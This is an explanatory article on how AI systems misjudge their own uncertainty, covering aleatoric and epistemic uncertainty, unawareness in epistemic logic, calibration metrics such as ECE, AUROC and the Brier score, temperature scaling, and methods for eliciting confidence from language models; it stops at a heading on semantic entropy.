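# How AI systems fail to know what they do not know: missing input, faulty memory and unknown unknowns

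## What an AI system can be uncertain about

Artificial intelligence systems that learn from data base their answers on the input they receive and on their weights, which are numbers set during training. Either can be incomplete or wrong. A system recognises its own ignorance if its confidence, the probability it gives or implies that its answer is correct, drops when the input or weights are flawed. Often the confidence stays high. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Image classifiers assign wrong labels with high probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two such misclassifications by a network called EfficientNet, which gave a probability of 83% to "typewriter keyboard" for one picture and 88% to "stone wall" for another.

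### From an input to a probability

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers, the colour values of the pixels. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers to produce one raw score per label. These scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

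Training sets the weights by going through labelled examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have given the correct label a higher probability. The outputs always sum to 1, but that alone does not make them reliable probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the raw outputs of such methods "pseudo-probabilities" at best. If a model is calibrated, the labels it gives a probability of 0.67 are right 67% of the time, but only a test can show whether it is calibrated.

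A language model works the same way with a much longer list of labels. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the context (the text, images and other data it has for the current task), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, if "urgent" has probability 0.5 and "review" has probability 0.9 after "urgent", then "urgent review" has probability 0.45.

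That 0.45 is the probability of a phrase, which can differ from the chance that the case really is urgent for several reasons. One is that many phrases share a meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same limited supply of probability, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one merely because its probability is split among more synonyms. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which one prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while a rewording with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the urgent meaning is still 0.60. Even that total only describes the model's wording. In Dixon's example, correcting it against known cases gives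 a probability of 0.51 that the patient's state is urgent.

Another reason is that training text records what people write, which is a skewed sample of the facts. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend also point out that later stages of training can change what a model's output probabilities mean. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has learned to reproduce honest reports of past tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model that has learned to give the best single answer to "how will it land?" should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right more often than any mixture of guesses. That probability is correct for the second model's task but useless as an estimate of how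 the coin behaves. Chatbots go through both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell which kind of probability a given output resembles. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write out a probability as part of its answer. Dixon is less keen on these written numbers, which may follow rounding habits, and found that phrase probabilities did better in his own experiments on two models.

### Three places where information can be missing or wrong

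Most obviously, an AI system can be uncertain about its current input. For example, someone may ask a chatbot about a photograph of a rash, but the upload fails and only the text arrives. If the model describes the rash anyway, it has produced a mirage answer, a description of an input it never received. Systems that rely on sensors have a similar problem. When mud covers a car's rear camera, the classifier receives a dark frame, and its softmax still produces probabilities that sum to 1, as it would for a clear frame.

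An AI system can also be uncertain about what its trained weights hold. Researchers call the facts a model can produce without looking anything up parametric knowledge. These facts can be missing or out of date. For example, the training text may never have mentioned which afternoon the town library closes early, or it may have contained last year's timetable. The weights generally don't store a date or source for each fact.

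An AI system can also be uncertain about its saved records, such as notes it keeps between conversations or the history of the conversation itself. Suppose an assistant noted a dentist's appointment for Tuesday, and its user later moved it to Thursday by telephone. The next reminder will be for Tuesday. The note reaches the model as part of its context, so one could class this as an input problem. It deserves separate treatment because the fault arose before the current task. The input is complete and legible, so checks on the present conversation would not reveal the error.

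### Chance and ignorance

An AI system can be uncertain about an answer because the case itself is random or ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, and the right data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about its meaning as about a coin toss, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

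A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. For example, one coin may be known to be fair, while another could have any bias, with every value equally likely. Averaging over the second coin's possible biases gives a probability of heads of 1/2, the same as for the first. The difference appears only when evidence comes in, or when a calculation keeps the possible biases separate instead of averaging them.

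The standard calculation measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the coin's true bias, and the epistemic part is the rest. The table adds a third coin, which has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability.

| Coin | Probability of heads | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) | Probability of heads after ten heads in a row |
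|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Any bias equally likely | 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 11/12 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definitions are less settled than the table suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a case like the third coin to show that experts disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. If it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. They also report other researchers' experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system that gives a figure for each may be measuring the same thing twice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem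 to researchers having only two terms for many concepts.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the system has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has a second, so what looked like chance was due to a missing input. Similarly, Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty from an ambiguous question is irreducible for a chatbot that must answer at once, but not for one that can ask what the user meant.

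More data may not reduce a system's epistemic uncertainty if it is all of the same kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two types of input. All training examples are of type A, and their labels are coin flips. A hidden switch, on or off with equal probability, fixes the label of every type B input. A system asked to predict a type B label has one bit of uncertainty, none of it due to chance. A million more type A examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single type B example would remove it. Young concludes that more of the same data reduces one part of epistemic uncertainty, while only data from elsewhere can reduce the other. The case is artificial, but real systems are in much the same position when they receive out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind not represented in the training data.

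### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is something a system lacks and indicates that it lacks. For example, a classifier may split its probability evenly between two labels, or a chatbot may reply that it cannot see a photograph. An unknown unknown is something the system lacks without its confidence reflecting the gap. In practice, it shows up as an error made with high confidence.

Negative introspection, a principle of epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge), separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns exactly. It says that if I do not know *p*, I know that I do not know it. In symbols, this is ¬K*p* → K¬K*p*, where K means "knows" and ¬ means "not". Known unknowns satisfy the principle. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example of an unknown unknown, which violates it. A man signs a contract to build a house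 without foreseeing that city rules might forbid the driveway where he wants it, as happened to the economist Oliver Hart. He does not know that the rules forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know, since the question never occurred to him.

Economists care about this because people cannot write contracts about contingencies they have not foreseen. Their usual models could not represent it, because they give the decision maker a list of possible states of the world and leave open only which one is true. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, object that such a person may be uncertain about the state but is not ignorant of the list. They distinguish being certain about *p*, being consciously uncertain about it, and not having it in mind. They define being aware of *p* as either knowing it or knowing that one does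 not know it. This is equivalent to negative introspection, so a logic that assumes negative introspection for every *p* assumes full awareness.

Dropping the principle of negative introspection is not enough, as Modica and Rustichini found in 1994. If the other customary rules stay and the only addition is that anyone aware of *p* is also aware of not-*p*, negative introspection can still be proved. Part of the problem is that ordinary inference lets someone who knows *p* conclude "*p* or *q*", which makes them aware of *q*. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 system therefore allows such inferences only between sentences built from the same basic facts.

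Dekel and colleagues went further, with a short proof that assumes three things about unawareness. First, someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that he does not know. Second, nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a specific event. Third, someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. Suppose, then, that a person is unaware of an event E.

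1. By the third condition he is unaware of his own unawareness of E.
2. By the first, applied to that unawareness, he does not know that he does not know about it.
3. By the second, "he does not know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state whatever, so it is as safe as a tautology.
4. So he fails to know something that is true in every possible state.

The standard models assume that people know whatever holds in every state, so nobody can be unaware of anything. A weaker model assumes only that people who know a fact also know whatever follows from it. But whatever holds in every state follows from any fact, so knowing even one fact would again rule out unawareness. In this model, a person who is unaware of one thing can't know anything.

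Dekel and colleagues trace the result to the use of a single list of states as both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own. If he is unaware of the driveway rule, his list should not include it. Later models are based on this diagnosis. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) generalises the state space to allow unawareness, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one axiom. Philosophers still argue over whether the 1998 result covers every sense of "aware".

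None of this proves anything about neural networks, which are not ideal reasoners. The economists' unaware person also cannot conceive of the event, whereas a classifier's confident error often concerns a label that was on its list with a tiny probability. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, because the question would have brought the subject to mind. The dangerous gaps for a chatbot are therefore likely to be the ones that no question mentions, such as a failed upload or an appointment that has moved.

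### Why the confidence does not cover its own sources

A system's confidence is the probability of an answer given its input, weights and records. The system therefore computes its confidence from the same input and memory whose faults that confidence should reflect. Suppose the assistant with the stale note gives 0.97 to "Tuesday". That may be an excellent estimate if the note is current. But if one such note in ten is out of date, the chance that the appointment really is on Tuesday is nearer 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.87, and the system can't get the 0.9 from the note itself. Training can supply part of this discount if the training data contained stale notes in similar proportion. The same discount would then apply to current and stale notes alike, unless something else in the context distinguished them.

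A probability model also spreads belief only over the possibilities it represents. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe belief as a fixed unit of mass, so one outcome can gain belief only if others lose it. If the cat, dog and fox classifier is shown a toaster, it still divides the whole unit among cat, dog and fox. They point out that even a careful estimate of a coin's bias, with its margin of error, fails if someone swaps the coin between tosses or if a new rule makes "invalid" a third outcome. Designers do add a label for "none of these", but the model must learn what belongs under it from examples that somebody thought to collect.

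A language model can always output the sentence "no photograph is attached", because its vocabulary can spell out any sentence and the softmax gives every token some probability above zero. Whether that sentence becomes likely when the photograph is missing depends on the model having learned to respond to the absence. The probabilities of the other answers do not show whether it has learned this.

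## Testing whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy

We can test whether a system's confidence can be trusted by asking it questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right.

### Running the test

The tester first collects cases like those the system will handle in use, each with a correct answer from a source other than the system. For a chatbot that answers a library's enquiries, this means several hundred real enquiries, including misspelt and half-finished ones, in roughly the proportions in which they arrive. New cases are best, because a system may do unusually well on cases from its training data.

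The tester then runs the system and saves each answer with its confidence. The confidence may be a token probability, a percentage that the model writes out, or the share of repeated attempts that agree, which the next section compares. The tester should record which one was used, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The exact prompt can also affect the result. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for written confidences on simple maths problems. When they also asked it to explain each confidence score, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 24% to 9%, although accuracy barely changed and o3 never gave the explanations.

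The tester should save the confidences before grading begins and hide them from the graders. Otherwise a grader may be more generous with a doubtful answer given with 99% confidence, or the tester may pick whichever confidence measure looks best.

Finally, the tester groups the answers by confidence and works out the share of correct answers in each group. Suppose System A answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

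| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, so System A is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.70. Most systems produce many different confidence values, so testers group the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains unless testers print the counts next to the points, which is helpful.

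### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For System A, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

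A system can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless. Suppose System B also gets 740 of the 1,000 questions right, but gives a confidence of 0.74 every time. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 260 wrong answers. Some language models come close to this. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) shows one reliability diagram in which accuracy clearly rises with confidence and another, with a lower ECE, in which the two are unrelated. This can happen when a model is usually right and almost always gives a very high confidence.

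The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ × P(c₊ = c₋)

Here c₊ is the confidence of the right answer and c₋ is the confidence of the wrong one. System A has 740 × 260 = 192,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 95,700 of them, and another 70,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (95,700 + 35,000) / 192,400, or about 0.68. For System B every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. It would be 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

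The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. When System A gives a confidence of 0.95, a right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum over all 1,000 answers is 182.5, so System A's Brier score is 0.1825. System B has a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score of 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74² = 0.1924.

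The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best average score by giving its true chance of being right. If the true chance is q and the system gives p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. If we recalibrate System A by replacing its confidences with the observed accuracies of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, its Brier score falls by 0.009 to 0.1735. This drop is the part of its original score that was due to miscalibration.

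| System | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.74 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.50 |
| A, recalibrated | 0.74 | 0 | 0.1735 | 0.68 |

The recalibrated system's ECE is 0 only because the corrections came from the same 1,000 answers. A fair test would need new ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Their view is reasonable if users will read the numbers as probabilities, but AUROC seems at least as important for testing whether a system recognises its own ignorance. A short table of corrections fixed System A's calibration, but no correction to System B's confidence could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues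 (2025) tested 80 models and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good discrimination.

### Temperature scaling

Replacing each confidence with an observed accuracy is easy when there are only three levels. For confidences that can take any value, *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common method. It divides every logit by the same positive temperature, T, before the softmax. In the earlier example, logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox gave "cat" a probability of 0.67. With T = 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and "cat" gets 0.51. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

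Engineers choose the temperature, T, using labelled cases kept out of training. They pick the value that minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability the system gives to the correct label for each case.

On a yes-or-no question, the confidence in the chosen answer depends only on d, the gap between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Dividing by T shrinks or stretches every gap in the same proportion, so the answer to a question with a wider gap still has the higher confidence. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change the ranking of the answers or the AUROC. If all of System A's questions were yes-or-no questions, the best temperature would be about 1.7. It would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.85 and one of 0.70 to 0.62, and leave 0.50 unchanged. The ECE would fall below 0.01, but the AUROC would still be 0.68.

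With three or more possible answers, the ranking of predictions by confidence can change, because confidence then depends on several gaps between scores. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, while scores of 1, 0 and −10 give 0.73. At T = 2, these become 0.58 and 0.62, so the order reverses without any new information about which answer is right.

Temperature scaling also can't correct a reported probability of exactly 1, which stays at 1 whatever the temperature. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini reported a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of queries from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

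Temperature scaling owes much of its reputation to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared two networks that sorted pictures into 100 categories, an older design with 5 layers and a newer one with 110. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.013. A more flexible method, with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised it from 0.165 to 0.255 because it fitted the quirks of the small set of held-out cases.

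Guo and colleagues suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that the overconfidence arises because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. These findings are about image and text classifiers from 2017 and do not carry over directly to language models. Tao and colleagues found that larger language models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones.

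### How post-training affects calibration

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations (instruction tuning) and often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. GPT-4 was still better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar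 probability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models are calibrated. The researchers had models answer each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a set, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, and pre-training tends to find such easy improvements. But the model can only make this adjustment if it can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up with each meaning, which is harder if it has to work out the answer in steps.

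Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one part of this argument, but their experiments are consistent with it. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format in six open-weight models. The average ECE on MMLU was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions with a plain prompt, and 0.22 for the tuned versions with the chat format, which marks off the user's messages from the model's. Instruction tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The harm to calibration varied widely, with tuning and the chat format together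 raising ECE from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own message than when the user supplied it.

Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to push nearly all the probability onto a single option, so most answers fall in the highest confidence bin. The effect varied between developers. Among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, it was strong in gpt-oss and Magistral and weaker in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning models.

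Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect of post-training in the Qwen3 family. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base models, and reasoning mode improved the results further. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the disagreement probably comes from the method. Tao and colleagues asked each model to reason briefly before answering, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are already poorly calibrated in that setting. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The tuned models were still worse when they asked for written percentages, but they asked about all four options, including the wrong ones. A tester therefore can't predict from these studies whether post-training has helped or harmed a particular product's calibration.

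*BaseCal* (2026) lists suggested reasons why post-training can harm calibration, including a bias in the rewards and "preference collapse", in which training towards preferred answers makes the alternatives less probable. However, post-training doesn't have to make calibration worse. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as a reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) improved calibration by fine-tuning models further with calibration as an explicit aim.

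A commercial reasoning model's calibration error can fall sharply without its confidence becoming a good guide to its accuracy. Han and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The calibration error was 83% for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 34% for o3. (Their measure squares the gaps before averaging, so it is not directly comparable with ECE.) When they replaced o3's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose only to 36%. o3's confidences were lower and more spread out than o1's, which reduces the error on an exam where o3 got only 20% of the answers right. o3's accuracy did not clearly rise with its confidence.

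Little public information is available about the calibration of newer commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Anyone who needs a calibration figure for such a model will probably have to measure it themselves.

### How the test can mislead

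The accuracy measured in a bin is unreliable when the bin has few answers. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the bin's accuracy and n is its number of answers. For System A's 600 answers at 0.95 confidence, the margin is about 0.03, so the gap of 0.10 is very unlikely to be chance. For its 100 answers at 0.50 confidence, the margin is about 0.10, so the true accuracy could well be 0.40 or 0.60. Getting a margin of 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.8 takes about 250 answers in that bin alone. The formula also fails when every answer in a bin is right, because it gives a margin of zero even for five answers. Han and colleagues left bins with fewer than 30 responses out of one of their plots.

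Small bins also make ECE too high on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 200 answers with confidences close to 0.8, and the tester divides them into ten bins of 20. The ECE will average about 0.07, although the true value is 0.

Wide bins can have the opposite effect. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.90 and 100 at 0.70, and is right on 80 of each. With separate bins, its ECE is 0.10. With one bin for everything above 0.6, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0. No choice of bins is standard. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten, and *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Studies also differ in whether they count only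 the chosen answer or every option, so ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable. A tester can guard against the effect of bin choice by fixing the bins in advance and checking whether other bins change the result much.

An average can also hide poor calibration on a subgroup, such as questions in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Suppose the recalibrated System A gives a confidence of 0.85 to 600 answers, 500 to questions in English and 100 to questions in Yoruba. If 450 of the English answers and 60 of the Yoruba answers are right, accuracy across the bin is 510 out of 600, or 0.85, which matches the confidence. But accuracy is 0.90 in English and 0.60 in Yoruba, so the confidence is 0.25 too high for the Yoruba answers. Testing each language separately would reveal the gap, provided the tester has enough cases in each. These numbers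 are invented, and published benchmarks may not supply real ones. For example, all the datasets that Müller and colleagues used are in English.

A subgroup like this becomes a bigger problem if the mix of cases changes after the test, a form of distribution shift. If the library service becomes popular with Yoruba speakers and they ask half of the questions in that bin, accuracy there falls to 0.75 while confidence stays at 0.85, even though the system has not changed. The difficulty of the questions can also shift. Müller and colleagues found a much higher ECE on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on factual questions, so a good result on factual questions is weak evidence of how the same model will do on harder tasks.

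Temperature scaling does not solve this problem, because engineers choose the temperature to suit a particular set of cases. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test cases all come from the same distribution. If a car maker chooses the temperature using clear frames from a rear camera, it has no evidence that the same temperature suits frames from a camera covered in mud.

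Testers can check for some shifts by repeating the test on deliberately altered cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) did this for image classifiers, measuring calibration on several altered or unusual image collections before and after temperature scaling. Testers can also grade a fresh sample of real cases every few months. This can reveal unexpected changes, but only after the system has been answering such cases for a while. Rare faults may still be missing from the sample. If one upload in 5,000 fails, a test of 1,000 enquiries will probably contain no failed uploads.

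## Getting a confidence estimate from a model

A language model's answer usually comes without a confidence estimate, so a tester must find a way to get one, and the options depend on the tester's access to the model. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-box methods, which need a model's weights or internal calculations, from closed-box methods, which work through the interface a company provides. Many commercial models allow only closed-box methods.

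The same example illustrates most of the methods. A visitor asks a library's chatbot which afternoon the library closes early. The correct answer is Thursday, but until last year it was Wednesday.

### Token probabilities

The estimate that takes the least extra computation is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, because the model calculates it anyway while generating the text. The tester requests token probabilities along with the text and picks out the tokens that carry the answer. If the reply is "Wednesday" and that token had a probability of 0.55, the confidence is 0.55. This method works only if the company that runs the model releases the probabilities.

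For multiple-choice questions, testers often divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. Müller and colleagues warn that this can hide uncertainty. If "A" has a probability of 0.04 and "B" has 0.01, A's share is 0.8, although the model put 95% of its probability on other outputs.

Confidence is harder to estimate for whole sentences, because multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives a lower result for a longer answer even if the content isn't doubtful. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 300-token answer has a probability of only 0.05. Testers often use a per-token average (the geometric mean) instead, but this can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. Suppose the day in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.4 and every other token has 0.99. The product is 0.33, but the average is 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting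 hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent, and concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

Claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove the effect of wording from a model's confidence. For each token, a second model sorts the likely alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The token's confidence is the share of the two groups' combined probability that belongs to the alternatives that keep the meaning. When Müller and colleagues multiplied these confidences across long answers, the products fell towards zero and did not track whether the answers were correct.

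Instruction tuning makes token probabilities less informative by pushing nearly all the probability onto one option, although a few Mistral models were exceptions. For example, a base model might give "Wednesday" 0.55 and "Thursday" 0.40, which shows some uncertainty. If the tuned version gives "Wednesday" 0.99, the output no longer shows that uncertainty, even though tuning added no information about the library.

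### Confidence stated in words

A tester who can see only a model's text output can ask the model how confident it is. After the model answers, the tester sends a second request, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your answer is correct?" This works with any chatbot and requires one short extra reply.

In a February 2026 study, Müller and colleagues tested this method on long answers to science and maths questions, as part of a comparison covering 685,000 answers. The models repeatedly gave the same few numbers, mostly high ones. In the instruction-tuned models, these numbers had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss models on difficult science questions. This fits the earlier finding that o3's stated confidences had barely lower calibration error than random numbers.

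Combining a model's stated confidence with a better signal can make the estimate worse. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared many estimators on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Agreement among repeated answers had an average AUROC of 0.615 alone and 0.584 when combined with stated confidence.

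The confidence a chatbot states is itself generated text. Müller and colleagues suspect that it reflects patterns learned from the training data and instruction tuning. If so, a chatbot could write "95%" after "Wednesday" just because confident answers usually look like that.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Researchers at Anthropic tried a method that avoids written numbers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model check its own answer in three steps:

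1. The model answers the question.
2. The program shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The program reads the probability that the model gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True).

The method needs one extra call to the model and the probability of a single token.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. They tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming. It separated right answers from wrong ones, even though the models tended to find their own answers plausible, and it worked better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. The examples improved AUROC less than they improved calibration.

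Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. If the prompt lists "Wednesday", "Thursday" and "Friday" as earlier attempts, their disagreement is a reason to give any one of them a lower probability. This takes more computation because the model has to produce the extra answers first.

P(True) did much worse when Müller and colleagues tested it on instruction-tuned and reasoning models. In several models it was close to 1 for nearly every answer and had no meaningful relation to correctness. The researchers suggest that these models commit to one line of reasoning before they judge the result. Kadavath and colleagues' findings are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, especially those that give long, reasoned answers.

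P(True) also comes from the same weights as the answer, so if they hold last year's timetable, "Wednesday" will probably look true as well.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also use the confidence measure from Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. The tester asks the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence estimate.

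If the library's chatbot answers "Wednesday" six times, "Thursday" three times and "Friday" once, its confidence in "Wednesday" is 0.6. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one.

Müller and colleagues compared four methods on long answers and found that answer frequency was the best calibrated. They drew ten answers per prompt, and more frequent answers were more often correct in both science and maths. The answers also varied more on harder exams. However, a program could easily compare the answers in these tasks, such as a number or a verdict on a listed option. Free text is harder to group by meaning, and grouping errors make the confidence estimate less accurate.

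Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error for a frequency of 0.6 is about 0.30, so the model's long-run frequency could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Ten samples can also miss an infrequent answer entirely. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will produce ten identical answers in about 60% of tests, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

### Semantic entropy

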